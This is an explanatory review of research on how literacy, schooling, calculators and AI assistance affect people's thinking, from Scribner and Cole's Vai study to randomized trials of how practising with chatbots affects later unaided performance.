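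They also kept lists. Guests at a funeral brought gifts of money or goods that the family would one day have to return, so somebody wrote down who had given what. Farmers recorded the income from their crops, and craftsmen recorded their customers' orders. Chairs lent for a public meeting had their owners' names on them. A few people kept diaries or wrote down clan histories and proverbs.

The researchers found almost no essays in the Vai script, meaning texts that examine an idea or argue for a position. Olson had this kind of writing in mind when he credited literacy with teaching people logic. Readers also rarely learned anything new from a text, since people kept their books to themselves and mainly read what they themselves had written.

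### Explaining a game to someone who isn't there

A letter writer can't point at things or see when the reader is puzzled. Scribner and Cole reasoned that people who wrote and read many letters would get used to working out what an absent person needed to know. They looked for a task that required this skill but no writing, so that people who couldn't write could take part on equal terms.

The researchers adapted a board game from research on children. Two players race their counters along a board of eight coloured stripes. On each turn, a player takes a chip from a cup, and its colour determines how the counter moves. The Vai already played ludo, which has a similar format, but this game was different enough to need explaining. The researchers taught it to people with very little talk. They then took the board away and asked each person to explain the game to someone who had never seen it.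 They also asked people to dictate a letter explaining the game to somebody far away.

Scribner and Cole counted how much information about the game each explanation contained and checked whether it described the board and pieces. Readers of the Vai script did far better than nonliterate people on both measures, in the dictated letter and face to face. The face-to-face result is more telling because people who write letters every week naturally know how to compose one, but here the skill had carried over to speech.

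The explanations even resembled Vai letters. In a letter from 1964, Moley Doma first announces that he is giving information and asking a favour. He then asks a relative for 40 dollars, because he has paid only 120 of the 160 dollars he owes for having timber sawn. A middle-aged farmer told the researchers that a correct letter must first "make the person to understand that you are informing him through words". Vai readers likewise nearly always said what sort of game it was, for example a race between two people, before they gave the rules. LCHC adds that people with more experience of the script were more likely to begin this way.

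High-school students came first, followed by Vai readers, Arabic readers and nonliterate people. Scribner and Cole had expected Arabic readers to come between Vai readers and nonliterate people because they wrote fewer letters than Vai readers. But we would also expect this order if the more able people in each village were the ones who had learned to read, so this task alone can't settle which explanation is right.

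### Making sense of separate syllables

Vai script is easy to learn but hard to read. Writers leave no spaces between words, so a reader faces the same problem as an English reader who sees NOWHERE, which could be "nowhere" or "now here". The script also does not mark tone, which changes the meaning of a word in spoken Vai, and writers differ in how they show vowel length. The researchers watched men say the syllables aloud over and over, with different tones and lengths, until the syllables "clicked" into words. The reader has to hold several syllables in mind at once to do this.

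If years of reading train this skill, it should also help people understand speech broken up by pauses. The researchers recorded a native speaker reading ordinary Vai sentences. In one version the speaker paused between words, and in the other between syllables, at one syllable every two seconds. Listeners had to repeat each sentence and answer a question about its meaning, without reading anything.

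Vai readers did better than Arabic readers and nonliterate people on the sentences presented syllable by syllable, and advanced Vai readers did better than those with basic skills. On the sentences presented word by word, Vai readers had no advantage over the other literate groups.

The word-by-word version makes this a good experiment because it used the same voice and the same kind of sentence, and also required people to listen, remember and repeat. If Vai readers had merely been more attentive, or more at ease with the testers, they should have beaten Arabic readers on both versions. However, all the literate groups did considerably better than nonliterate people on the word-by-word sentences. Scribner and Cole gave this gap little weight. It could be an effect of literacy in any script, or more capable people may tend to become literate.

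A third set of tasks used rebus-like picture puzzles. For example, the Vai words for "chicken" and "paddle", said together with some changes in sound, make the word for "waterside". The researchers showed people pictures of a chicken and a paddle and asked what place they represented. Nonliterate people solved about half of these puzzles. Vai readers did much better, especially when several sounds had to change.

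### Arabic and memory

Boys in a Qur'anic school learn long passages word for word and in order. The researchers wondered whether this made them better at memorising in general or only at this kind of memorising, so they gave people three memory tasks.

In the first task, people heard one word and repeated it, then heard a second and had to recall both in order, and so on up to 16 words. Scribner and Cole chose this task because the list grows much as a passage does when a boy learns it by heart. Students from the English schools did best, followed by Arabic readers, who recalled more words and kept them in better order than Vai readers and nonliterate people did. Arabic readers had no advantage in the other two tasks, which were retelling a story and recalling a list of words in any order.

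Set side by side, the comparisons between the two groups of readers look like this:

| Task | Which group did better |
|---|---|
| Explaining a board game | Vai script readers |
| Sentences heard syllable by syllable | Vai script readers |
| Sentences heard word by word | No difference |
| Word list that grows by one each time | Arabic readers |
| Retelling a story | No difference |
| Word list recalled in any order | No difference |

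This pattern is the best evidence in the project. If Vai readers had simply been cleverer than Arabic readers, they should have done better on the growing list too, but they did worse. A difference in general ability can't easily explain why each group did better on the tasks that resembled its own habits. The pattern doesn't completely rule out selection, since a man with a good ear may enjoy the script more and stick with it, and a boy with a poor memory may leave Qur'anic school early. But to produce these results, selection would have to work separately for each skill.

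### The practice account

Scribner and Cole concluded that literacy affects people's thinking in specific ways. They called their explanation "literacy as practice". According to Spinuzzi, their 1981 book defines a practice as something people do repeatedly, for a purpose, with a particular technology and particular knowledge. Writing letters in Vai is one practice and reciting the Qur'an is another. Each builds the skills it exercises, and those skills help with other tasks to the extent that the tasks require them.

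Cole and two colleagues had made a similar point about school by comparing it with carpentry. A master carpenter has learned to measure, saw and cut mitred corners. Nobody would expect this to make him a skilled electrician or ballet dancer, although all three need good coordination. But people do tend to expect reading to improve other skills, perhaps because school has taught them to use it for so many things.

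The practice account also covers what should happen as people find more uses for writing. Most Vai writers used the script for a few separate purposes, and combining two of them, for instance by writing a letter to share out the proceeds of a funeral feast, was near the limit of what people did with it. When Vai tradesmen begin to write to customers they have never met, they have to explain more, and their skill at explaining should depend less on who the reader is. Scribner and Cole expected people's skills to spread to a wider range of tasks as they used writing for more kinds of work, until the practice account and the literacy thesis predicted much the same results. They thought even the logical skills Olson described might appear in people who regularly analyzed arguments in writing, though not in people who learned the same texts by heart.

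That makes the account hard to test in a country where everyone reads and writes for dozens of purposes. If a British office worker reasons well about unfamiliar problems, either theory can explain it. The Vai were useful to study because they used their script for so few purposes.

A second weakness is that the account has no measure of how alike two tasks are. The American psychologists Edward Thorndike and Robert Woodworth had argued in 1901 that skill transfers only between tasks with "identical elements", but what counted as an element was still disputed. Scribner and Cole admitted that they had no theory to settle this. Without one, a defender of the practice account could call two tasks similar whenever skill transferred between them and dissimilar whenever it didn't. The Vai study avoids this problem because the researchers predicted before running the tests that letter writing should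 help with the board game and knowing the script should help with separate syllables, and either prediction could have failed.

### How far the results can be trusted

Nobody was assigned to learn the script, and Smith found that no one in his town had been made to learn it. Seven of the 18 had received some encouragement, and most of the others had taken it up on their own initiative. When he asked what made a good student of the script, people put obedience first and cleverness second. If they were right, the readers were probably a little brighter or more persistent than their neighbours to start with. The researchers also found that men and people from families of higher standing were more likely to read. Regression can adjust for measured differences like these, but not for unmeasured ones such as curiosity.

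This problem weakens the positive results much more than the negative ones. If the readers were brighter to begin with, they should have scored higher on sorting and logic even if the script had no effect. They didn't, which strengthens the case against a general effect. A difference in initial ability could more easily explain the gains on the board game, so the case for attributing them to the script depends on the pattern of results across tasks.

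The team also tested people at only one point in time. Advanced readers did better with separate syllables than beginners, which could mean that practice builds the skill or that people without the knack tend to give up. Some gave up for other reasons, such as a former paramount chief who told Smith that he had never finished learning because he was too busy carrying passengers to Monrovia by canoe. To separate the effect of practice from the effect of people giving up, the researchers would have had to test the same people before they learned the script and again some years later.

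The readers were nearly all men. Only one of the 18 readers in Smith's town was a woman, and her husband had taught her. The results therefore provide very little evidence about women, whose daily lives and duties differed from men's.

Vai readers also used writing for a narrow range of purposes. In one sample, 78% had never exchanged a letter with a stranger. They wrote to people who already knew the background, which demands far less of a writer than explaining something to the public. Because the people studied wrote little, the study can't show what extensive writing would do. Scribner and Cole acknowledged this and left open whether practice in writing arguments might improve reasoning.

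The nonliterate people had also been exposed to writing. Many sent letters through scribes, and all lived in a society that had had its own script for well over a century. If the effects of writing had spread to everyone through conversation, a comparison between literate and nonliterate neighbours would miss them. Finally, the gains appeared in tests the researchers had set up. Scribner and Cole doubted that Vai readers were better in general "at communicating anything to anybody", and they had not observed how well people explained things in daily life.

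### Goody's reply

Goody knew the Vai material well, having published an article with Cole and Scribner in 1977 about a Vai Muslim association that governed itself by a written constitution and by-laws. In 1987 he replied that the tests did not refute him, because he had been writing about what happens to a society over centuries, as people build up a stock of written works and of methods that depend on writing. A farmer who learns a script in two months and uses it to write to his cousins has no such stock to draw on, so testing him can show only what the skill does for one person, not what writing does to a civilisation.

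According to Scribner and Cole, a Vai community in Monrovia reportedly kept its land in a dispute because an elderly kinsman had written the names of the original deed-holders in his book. Writing made a large difference to these people, though most of them probably couldn't read and nobody's reasoning had to change. No test of memory or logic would have detected this effect. Goody makes a similar argument about government in the extract published by New Learning Online. He argues that writing affects bureaucracies much more directly than families, for example because officials can be chosen by written examination.

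Scribner and Cole had already accepted much of this. They wrote in 1978 that new kinds of text may have been necessary for new ways of thinking to first arise. But once a way of thinking exists, people can pass it on by talking, as a teacher does with a pupil.

If, as Goody's defence holds, the effects of writing belong to societies and build up over centuries, nobody can conclude that a particular person who can't read is unable to think abstractly. Yet the calls for literacy programmes rested on that conclusion. The defence also doesn't cover Greenfield and Ong, who wrote about the minds of individuals. Goody's own claim could still be true, but it is much harder to test, because so few societies have many centuries of writing to compare. The Vai provide a little evidence against it. Scribner and Cole found that 150 years with a script had made little difference to how the Vai farmed, traded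 or taught. A supporter of Goody could reasonably answer that 150 years is not very long, and that Arabic and English had already taken over religion and government.

### Five methods that carry over

Whatever one thinks of the practice account, the methods behind it would work for other technologies, AI included.

1. **Separate the confounded cause.** Scribner and Cole looked for people who had literacy without schooling. They also compared two kinds of literate people with each other, which helped even more, because both groups had taken the trouble to study something.

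2. **Observe use first.** The first year's tests came from theories about what writing ought to do, and produced little. Smith's experience shows that a questionnaire is not enough either. He asked people what work they would like their children to do and what work they thought their children would do, and they complained that he had just asked them that. Living in the town let him check such answers against what people did.

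3. **Derive tasks from use.** A good task needs the skill that people practise but not the tool itself, so that people who have never used the tool can attempt it. The researchers should also write down who they expect to do better before they test anyone.

4. **Test near and far transfer.** A single study should cover both. If the Vai project had used only the board game, it would have looked like support for the literacy thesis, and if it had used only the sorting tasks, literacy would have seemed to do nothing.

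5. **Report null results.** The finding that Arabic readers were no better at retelling a story is what shows that their skill with the growing list was specific. Had Scribner and Cole published only the tasks on which some group came out ahead, readers would have seen a series of benefits and might well have concluded that literacy improves the mind in general.

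## Did later studies find wider effects of literacy and schooling?

Among the Vai, reading without schooling had little effect on performance on general reasoning tests, but that evidence comes from only one people and one script. The Cree of northern Canada also have a syllabic script that people learn independently of school. Berry and Bennett (1989), in *Syllabic Literacy and Cognitive Performance Among the Cree*, surveyed four Cree communities and found that about two-thirds of people could read the script. They tested a smaller group on general, spatial, language and reading ability, and used regression to estimate separately the effects of schooling and of knowing the script.

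Schooling mattered more than the script. It most affected general ability and English, and had a smaller effect on spatial ability. People with more schooling were worse at reading the Cree script, perhaps because they had spent years in English-speaking classrooms while others were using the script. Another possibility is that older people had both less schooling and more practice with the script.

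Like the Vai study, the Cree study found no broad effect of literacy. It is less informative about whether literacy improves specific skills, because tests of broad abilities could easily miss a gain as narrow as the Vai readers' skill with separate syllables.

Huettig and Mishra (2014), in *How Literacy Acquisition Affects the Illiterate Mind*, review experiments on adults who can't read. They doubt that anyone can fully separate literacy from schooling, because they think all reading lessons, even those outside a classroom, are somewhat like school. They are probably right, which makes the Vai result more striking. If learning the script had given people a little schooling, they should have done slightly better on the tests that schooling improves, but they showed no such advantage. Huettig and Mishra also point out that the Vai script conveys a writer's message only roughly, so a different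 kind of script might have other effects, and the alphabet does have at least one.

### Hearing the separate sounds in a word

To use an alphabet, a reader has to know that "cat" and "bat" each have three sounds and differ only in the first. Children become much better at separating words into sounds between five and six, when many also start learning to read. Studies of children therefore can't easily show whether the improvement comes from reading or from growing up.

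Morais, Cary and colleagues (1979) avoided this problem in *Does awareness of speech as a sequence of phones arise spontaneously?* by testing adults in a poor farming district of Portugal. Thirty of them could not read. Another thirty, from the same background, had learned to read at 15 or later, in classes run by the government, the army or their employers. Half of each group had to remove the first sound from what the experimenter said, so that "purso" became "urso", the Portuguese for "bear". The other half had to add a sound.

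The most informative items involved changing one invented word into another, such as "osa" into "posa", because with real words people can sometimes find the answer by searching their memory for a word that sounds similar. On the invented words, the late readers were right 72% of the time and the nonreaders 19%. Half of the nonreaders got all of these items wrong, while every late reader got at least one right.

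Nobody had assigned these people to reading classes at random, so the late readers may have been quicker learners to start with. Late readers who had earned a certificate scored 79% and those who hadn't scored 55%, which could reflect either better reading or more ability. But a difference in general ability doesn't explain a second result from Morais and colleagues, who asked 12 other nonreaders from the same background to reverse the order of two syllables or of two single sounds. The nonreaders got 48% of the syllable items right but only 9% of the single-sound items, so they evidently understood the task. Morais, Bertelson and colleagues (1986) tested new groups and again found a large difference in how well they could remove the first consonant.

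Huettig and Mishra describe two studies that narrow the cause. In China, people who could read only Chinese characters did about as badly as nonreaders, while those who also knew an alphabet did about as well as late readers. The other study tested elderly speakers of Serbo-Croat who had never been to school. Some had attended reading courses for up to a month during the Second World War, and more than 40 years later, only those who had taken the courses did well. Literacy in general can't be responsible if people who read only Chinese characters lack the skill. A little instruction in an alphabet seems to be enough, and its effect can last for decades.

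These results fit Olson's later, narrower claim that writing gives people a model for thinking about speech. They don't show whether readers draw better conclusions, and people can talk and understand each other well without knowing what a phoneme is.

### Does the change reach reasoning?

Reading seems to affect more than the analysis of sounds. Huettig and Mishra report that people with little literacy took longer to find a thin chicken among fat ones on a screen. In another experiment, people listened to everyday sentences while looking at four objects. When a sentence was leading up to the word "door", highly literate listeners looked at the door before hearing the word, and the others looked more than a second later.

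But many of these comparisons have the same flaw as the early studies of literacy. In one of Huettig and Mishra's own experiments in India, the high-literacy group averaged 15 years of schooling and the low-literacy group averaged two.

The choice of task matters too. In a Portuguese study, readers named more animals than nonreaders, but the two groups did equally well at naming foods they could buy at a supermarket. A researcher who used only the animal task might have concluded that nonreaders had trouble searching their memories.

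Luria made a bolder claim about perception when he reported that most of his uneducated subjects in Uzbekistan did not see common optical illusions. He was so excited that he sent Vygotsky a telegram about it. However, Huettig and Mishra quote a 1934 paper in which Luria wrote that nearly everyone he examined had succumbed to the illusions "just as we do".

Huettig and Mishra recount an experiment from Scribner and Cole's 1981 book on the Vai. People who couldn't read did badly on a problem whose first premise was that all houses in Liberia are made of iron, and many rejected the premise because they knew it was false. They did much better when told that all stones on the moon are blue and asked about a stone that a man saw there, because they had no beliefs about moon stones that conflicted with the premise. This doesn't fully explain the responses to Luria's bear problem, since his villagers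 had never been to Novaya Zemlya either. Huettig and Mishra conclude that effects on reasoning and problem-solving seem to come more from formal education than from learning to read.

Brain imaging suggests that learning to read changes how the brain processes what people see and hear. Dehaene and colleagues (2010), in *How Learning to Read Changes the Cortical Networks for Vision and Language*, scanned 63 adults, of whom 10 could not read, 22 had learned as adults and 31 had learned as children. In people who read better, an area on the underside of the left hemisphere responded more strongly to written words, and an area involved in processing speech sounds responded more strongly to spoken sentences. Most of the changes also appeared in people who had learned as adults. This fits what Morais found, but the volunteers were looking at images and listening to speech, so the scans can't show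 whether they reasoned differently.

Skeide and colleagues (2017), in *Learning to Read Alters Cortico-Subcortical Cross-Talk in the Visual System of Illiterates*, scanned adults in India before and after teaching them to read. After six months of lessons, activity in the visual cortex was more closely coordinated with activity in deeper parts of the brain, and the increase was larger in people whose reading improved more. This finding again concerns vision rather than reasoning. To test the literacy thesis directly, researchers would have to offer reading lessons by lottery and then test the reasoning of everyone who entered, including those who lost.

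### Abacuses and calculators

Researchers have run similar experiments with other aids to thought. Children who learn "mental abacus" first practise on a real abacus, then do sums by imagining one and moving its beads in their heads. Experts can add long columns of numbers very fast. In *Learning Mathematics in a Visuospatial Format*, Barner and colleagues (2016) followed 204 children in India for three years, starting when the children were between five and seven. The researchers randomly assigned some to learn the technique and compared them with children who had ordinary mathematics lessons.

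The children who had learned mental abacus became better at arithmetic than the others. The training did not improve their working memory, which is the ability to hold and manipulate information for a short time, but children who began with better spatial working memory benefited more from it. A researcher who tested only skilled abacus users might well find that they had excellent spatial memory and mistakenly attribute it to the abacus.

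Calculators are closer to a tool that does the work for its user. *Effects of Hand-Held Calculators in Precollege Mathematics Education* (Hembree and Dessart, 1986) pooled 79 reports. Pupils' pencil-and-paper skills generally improved when they used calculators alongside traditional teaching. The exception was the fourth grade (about age nine or ten), where sustained use seemed to hold average pupils back. Perhaps children of that age still need to practice the procedures that a calculator replaces. But the result could also be chance, since so many grades were compared.

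Ellington (2003) combined 54 studies in *A Meta-Analysis of the Effects of Calculators on Students' Achievement and Attitude Levels*. Pupils who had used calculators in class did better when they could also use them in the test. When they couldn't, the results were mixed, with no sign overall that calculators had harmed their skills. These averages come from lessons where a teacher was also teaching mathematics and pupils still had to work out which calculation to do, so they are poor evidence about pupils who have a tool solve the whole problem.

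### What an extra year of school does

Schooling has broader effects, but they are hard to measure because clever children tend to stay in school longer. Ritchie and Tucker-Drob (2018), in *How much does education improve intelligence?*, pooled 142 estimates, covering more than 600,000 people, from studies that used three designs to try to get around this selection problem. The estimates are in IQ points, on a scale with a standard deviation of 15.

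| Design | Who was compared | Gain per extra year | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier test scores | People with similar scores when young who then got different amounts of education | 1.2 | 0.8 to 1.6 |
| Change in the law | People who did and did not have to stay in school longer | 2.1 | 0.9 to 3.2 |
| Birthday cutoff | Children in adjacent school years, after allowing for age | 5.2 | 4.2 to 6.3 |

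Norway raised compulsory schooling from seven years to nine in the 1960s, but districts made the change at different times. Researchers could therefore compare young men schooled under the old and new rules, using the intelligence test they took on entering military service. They estimated that each extra year of schooling raised scores by 3.7 points.

The largest estimate in the table needs the most caution because it comes from children aged about ten, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob found no study of this design that had tested whether the gains lasted into adulthood. In the studies that adjusted for earlier scores, the gain from an extra year shrank from about 2.2 points at age 18 to 0.5 at age 83. The studies of changes in the law, which included people up to about 71, showed no significant decline with age.

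The adjustment for earlier scores is also imperfect. Suppose two children both score 100 at age ten, and only one goes to university. The test is a noisy measure, and the child who went to university was probably a little more able at 18 than the score suggested. An analysis that treats the two as equal will count part of that difference as an effect of university.

*A formal model accounting for measurement reliability shows attenuated effect* (Eriksson, Sorjonen and colleagues, 2024) corrected for this error in one of the British datasets that Ritchie and Tucker-Drob had used. It also allowed for the crudeness of the adult numeracy test, which had only 23 possible scores. The estimated gain fell to 0.4 points per year of higher education. This casts doubt on the smallest estimate in the table, but not on the studies of school-leaving laws, which don't depend on an early test to make the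 groups comparable.

### General ability or separate skills

People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, and psychologists summarise this tendency with a statistical factor called *g*, for general ability. If schooling raises test scores by raising *g*, it should also help with every other task that draws on general ability, including tasks nobody has taught. But pupils could also score higher by learning more words and getting better at particular kinds of puzzle.

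In the birthday-cutoff studies, an extra year of school raised scores by 6.2 points on tests of taught material, such as reading and arithmetic, and by 3.8 points on other tests, so the benefits extended beyond what was taught. But Ritchie and Tucker-Drob could not determine whether schooling raises *g*, because nearly all the studies they analyzed reported scores on separate tests rather than a general factor.

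Ritchie, Bates and Deary (2015), in *Is Education Associated With Improvements in General Cognitive Ability*, had studied this question in 1,091 people in Scotland, most of whom had taken an intelligence test in 1947, at age 11. At about 70, they took ten varied tests. The researchers compared three statistical models. In the first, education affected the later scores only through general cognitive ability (*g*). In the second, it affected *g* and also scores on some individual tests. In the third, it affected scores on individual tests directly and had no effect on *g*.

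The last model fitted best. It linked education to scores on seven of the ten tests, most strongly a test of verbal memory, but not to the other three, which tested holding and reordering items in memory. However, all three models fitted the data well, and the direct effects were small. The study was also observational. It used a test taken at age 11 to adjust for ability and relied on people's memories of how long they had been in school.

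*Schooling substantially improves intelligence* (Judd, Sauce and Klingberg, 2022) seems at first to show the opposite. The study used the birthday cutoff to measure the effect of schooling on 6,567 American children aged 9 to 11. A year of school raised scores for acquired knowledge by 0.22 standard deviations, and scores for reasoning with new material and for working memory by 0.14 each. It also raised *g*, a single score combining the tests, by about 0.14.

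This is good evidence that school improves a range of abilities, including some that people often think of as fixed. It doesn't refute the Scottish result, because a *g* score is calculated from the individual tests and will rise if schooling separately raises scores on several of them. To decide between the two explanations, researchers would need to include tasks unlike anything in school and check whether schooling raises all the scores in the pattern that a change in *g* would produce.

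One such task is navigation. *Education Is Positively and Causally Linked With Spatial Navigation Ability* used rises in the school-leaving age to study how well people in several countries navigated in a game, and found that more education led to better navigation. Schools don't usually teach this skill, so the result is better evidence of far transfer than a gain in vocabulary would be. The effect could still be indirect. People who stay in school longer often get different jobs, and Ritchie and Tucker-Drob suggest that more complex work may sustain the benefits of education in later life.

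### Why school reaches further than a script

The tests that Cole and colleagues gave in Yucatán suggest that people learn more than facts in school. Schooling made little difference when it was obvious what to do, as when people sorted pictures from distinct categories, but a large difference when they had to choose between competing ways of sorting. In memory tests, secondary-school students tended to regroup a list by category as they recalled it, without being told to. Less educated people knew the categories but didn't use them this way.

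Cole and colleagues tentatively concluded that educated people do more with the information they have when a task leaves the method open. Such a habit would help with many kinds of problems. A few years of school were also enough to get people reasoning from the premises of a logic puzzle, as Scribner's schooled adults in Africa did.

The practice account can explain why schooling has broader effects than a syllabic script or an abacus. Schoolchildren spend years on dozens of kinds of problems, many of no immediate use, and they have to keep going when they would rather stop. The evidence so far suggests that a tool for thinking changes particular skills, and that wider changes come from long and varied practice. But none of these studies varied the range of practice while keeping the hours the same, so although variety is a likely reason for the breadth of schooling's effects, the time pupils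 spend in school may explain much of it.

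## Do people do worse on their own after AI help is taken away?

According to the practice account, people build a skill by exercising it, so those who hand the exercises to a chatbot should end up less skilled. To test this, researchers randomly assign people to practise a skill with or without AI, then give everyone the same test without AI.

The control group practises on its own during the session, often with corrections, so a lower score in the AI group doesn't necessarily mean that anyone got worse.

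### Ten minutes of practice

Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026), in *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, ran three experiments of this kind with American adults recruited online. In the first, people worked through 12 fraction problems, which began with 3/5 + 1/4 and built up to three-step calculations. The AI group had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had already given it each problem and solution, so typing "answer?" produced the right answer at once. Then the assistant disappeared without warning, and everyone did three more problems alone. People could skip any problem, and their pay didn't depend on their score.

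Among the 305 people in the analysis, the AI group solved 57% of the test problems and the control group solved 74% (Cohen's d = −0.45, 95% interval −0.69 to −0.22). The AI group also skipped more problems, 20% compared with 11%.

Much of that gap may have come from how Liu and colleagues chose whom to analyse. They wanted only people who could do basic fractions, so they dropped anyone who failed an attention check or solved fewer than three of the 12 practice problems. This removed 43 of the 163 people in the control group but only 6 of the 191 in the AI group. People who couldn't add fractions could pass in the AI group by copying answers, so the weakest people stayed in that group but were dropped from the control group.

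A rough calculation shows how much this could matter. If the same share of the AI group, about 26%, would have failed without help, then about 44 such people are still in the analysis. If those 44 solved 20% of the test problems, the other 141 must have solved about 69% to bring the group's average to 57%, which would put those 141 about 5 points behind the control group instead of 17. The 20% is a guess, but a reasonable one for people who can't do fractions.

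Liu and colleagues noticed the flaw and repeated the experiment with 667 new people. This time everyone first tried three easy problems without help, and the researchers used the results to decide whom to exclude. The two groups lost similar shares of people, 11.7% and 12.9%. The researchers also gave the control group a sidebar of worked solutions that everyone had already seen, and removed it before the test, just as they removed the AI group's assistant.

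With these changes, the AI group solved 71% of the test problems and the control group 77%, among 585 people (d = −0.20, interval −0.36 to −0.03). The AI group skipped 10% of the problems and the control group 7%, a difference that could easily be chance. In all three experiments the AI group was slightly larger than the control group, perhaps because some people who had to work alone quit early. To check whether this mattered, the researchers looked only at people who had solved every pretest problem. The AI group still did worse, scoring 78% compared with 85% for the control group.

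In the third experiment, people read pairs of short texts and chose which of four answers best described how one writer would respond to the other. After five practice questions, they answered three alone. Among 168 people, the AI group got 76% right and the control group 89% (d = −0.42, interval −0.73 to −0.11). The AI group skipped 8% of the questions and the control group 1%. Skips included any answer given in under five seconds, which is too fast for anyone to have read the texts.

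The reading gap is twice the size of the one in the repeated fraction experiment, but the comparison between the AI and control groups is less clean. The control group's sidebar offered general tips that the AI group never saw, such as reading the question first and eliminating answers that are partly wrong. These tips are well known, but they could explain part of the gap.

### How much of the gap is giving up?

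The solve rate counts a skipped problem as a wrong answer, so a low rate can mean that people tried and failed or that they didn't try. Dividing the share of problems solved by the share attempted gives a rough success rate for the problems people did attempt. For the AI group in the first experiment, that success rate is 0.57 / 0.80 = 0.71.

| Experiment | Group | Solved | Skipped | Solved, of those attempted |
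|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions | AI | 57% | 20% | 71% |
| | Control | 74% | 11% | 83% |
| Fractions, repeated | AI | 71% | 10% | 79% |
| | Control | 77% | 7% | 83% |
| Reading | AI | 76% | 8% | 83% |
| | Control | 89% | 1% | 90% |

If the AI groups had attempted as many problems as the control groups, with the success rates in the last column, they would have solved about 63%, 73% and 82%, closing roughly two-fifths of each gap. By this estimate, more than half of the difference comes from problems that people tried and got wrong, and the rest from giving up.

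This split only describes how many points were lost to skipped problems and how many to wrong answers. People probably skip problems they would have got wrong anyway, which raises the success rate on the remaining problems for whichever group skips more. On the other hand, someone who has stopped caring can enter any fraction to get to the next screen, and that counts as an attempt. Skipping can also reflect ability, since a person who has forgotten how to divide fractions has an obvious reason to skip. Liu and colleagues nevertheless treat it as a measure of persistence that is independent of ability, because wrong answers carried no penalty.

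### Does it matter what kind of help people get?

In the repeated fraction experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the AI group how they had used the assistant. Most (61%) said they had mainly asked it for answers, 27% said they had asked for hints or clarifications, and 12% said they hadn't used it. On the test, those who asked for answers solved 65% of the problems, those who asked for hints or clarifications solved 76%, and those who didn't use it solved 89%. The control group solved 77%.

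Hints may be safe and answers harmful, but the groups may also have differed from the start, because people chose how to use the AI. Those who ignored it beat the control group by 12 points. Ignoring the AI can't have made them better at fractions, so they were presumably better, or keener, to begin with. The people who asked for answers may likewise have been weaker or less keen. The groups' pretest scores didn't differ significantly, but three easy problems are a poor measure of ability or motivation.

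Liu and colleagues also report that the people who asked for answers scored 11 points lower on the test than on their own pretest. This drop does not necessarily mean they lost skill, because the pretest contained only one-step problems, while two of the three test problems had more steps. Someone whose skill had not changed would probably have scored lower too.

To find out whether the kind of help matters, researchers have to assign it at random. Bastani, Bastani and colleagues did this at a large high school in Turkey in *Generative AI Without Guardrails Can Harm Learning* (2024; published in *PNAS* in 2025). Nearly 1,000 students took part in four 90-minute sessions covering about 15% of the term's mathematics. In each session, a teacher went over a topic, the students practised, and then they took a closed-book exam. Both the practice and the exam counted towards their grades.

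Each class either worked from textbooks and notes, as a control, or used one of two versions of GPT-4. The school had already put students into ordinary classes at random, and the main analysis leaves out the honours classes. GPT Base behaved much like ChatGPT. GPT Tutor had the correct solution to each problem, a list of common mistakes from the teachers, and instructions to give hints but never the full answer. The table shows the results in points out of 100, with the AI classes relative to the control classes.

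| Group | Practice | Unaided exam |
|---|---|---|
| Control (average score) | 28 | 32 |
| GPT Base (difference) | +14 | −5.4 |
| GPT Tutor (difference) | +36 | −0.4 |

People often quote the GPT Base result as a 17% drop, which is 5.4 points divided by the control group's score of 32. The standard error that Bastani and colleagues report implies a 95% interval from about −10 to −1 points. The effect is about −0.2 standard deviations, nearly the same as in Liu and colleagues' repeated fraction experiment. The two studies used different people, tests and models, so their agreement is a good reason to take an effect of about this size seriously.

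For GPT Tutor, the interval runs from about −3 to +2 points, which rules out both a large loss and a large gain. Students who used the tutor more than doubled their practice scores, but afterwards they did about as well alone as students who had practiced with a textbook. They thought they had done better on the exam. Students who used GPT Base did not notice that they had learned less.

GPT Base might also have taught students bad methods. When Bastani and colleagues asked it for the answer to each practice problem ten times, it was right only 51% of the time. They could check whether this had misled students because every exam problem closely matched a practice problem. If it had, students should have done especially badly on exam problems that matched the practice problems GPT Base got wrong through faulty reasoning, but there was no clear sign of that. The chat logs suggest that students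 did worse because they mostly just asked for the answer and copied it down.

We can't tell from the trial which feature of GPT Tutor made the difference, because it was given both the correct solutions and an instruction to withhold them. The evidence from the twin problems suggests that withholding answers mattered more. Liu and colleagues' results also suggest this, since their assistant had the correct answers in advance and people still did worse after using it.

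Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026), in *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, varied the price of help. People worked on logic puzzles in which they used five clues to put six objects in the right order. They worked alone for about 8 minutes, then for 20 minutes with or without help, then alone again. The "AI" was a button that revealed the correct position of one randomly chosen object. Each press cost a tenth of a point in one group and nearly twice that in another, and points were worth money.

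All three groups got much faster at placing objects correctly. Between the first and last phases, the rate rose by 1.95 correct objects per minute in the group without help, 1.66 in the group with expensive help and 1.32 in the group with cheap help. This order would fit with help interfering with learning, but the evidence is weak. With 124 people in the analysis, chance alone would produce a gap as large as the one between the cheap-help group and the group without help nearly one time in ten.

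In the last phase, the groups were equally accurate, but people who had had cheap help took an average of 112 seconds per puzzle, compared with 92 for those who had had no help and 87 for those who had had expensive help.

Wu and colleagues also found that people improved more if they worked on a puzzle for longer before pressing the button, whereas the number of presses made no difference. If this finding holds up, people could ask for plenty of help as long as they try first. But the study didn't randomly assign people to wait, so it may be that patient people both wait longer and learn more. The interval around the estimate also only just excludes zero.

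### Longer use and later tests

Liu and colleagues tested people immediately after removing the assistant, Bastani and colleagues in the same class period, and Wu and colleagues within the hour. A teacher or an employer would care more about how people perform over the following month.

Barcaui (2025), in *ChatGPT as a cognitive crutch*, randomly divided 120 business students at a Brazilian university into two groups and gave them two weeks to prepare a ten-minute talk on a topic in artificial intelligence. One group could use ChatGPT, while the other could use only course notes, textbooks and ordinary web searches. After 45 days, the students took a surprise test of 20 multiple-choice questions. The ChatGPT group got 57.5% right and the other group 68.5%, a difference of 0.68 standard deviations (interval 0.24 to 1.12).

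This is the best evidence so far that the effect can outlast the session, and the effect is considerably larger than in the Turkish classrooms. But only 85 of the 120 students took the test. Similar numbers dropped out of each group, though the dropouts in one group may have differed from those in the other. Barcaui did not monitor whether the control group avoided AI, and more than 60% of that group were frequent users. If some of them used it, the true gap is probably larger. The test covered all the topics, while each student had presented only one, so it measured more than memory of what the student had prepared.

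Barcaui interprets the result as faster forgetting and draws a steeper forgetting curve for the ChatGPT group. However, Barcaui did not test the students at the start and set both curves to begin at 100%. The ChatGPT students may have forgotten more, or they may never have learned as much.

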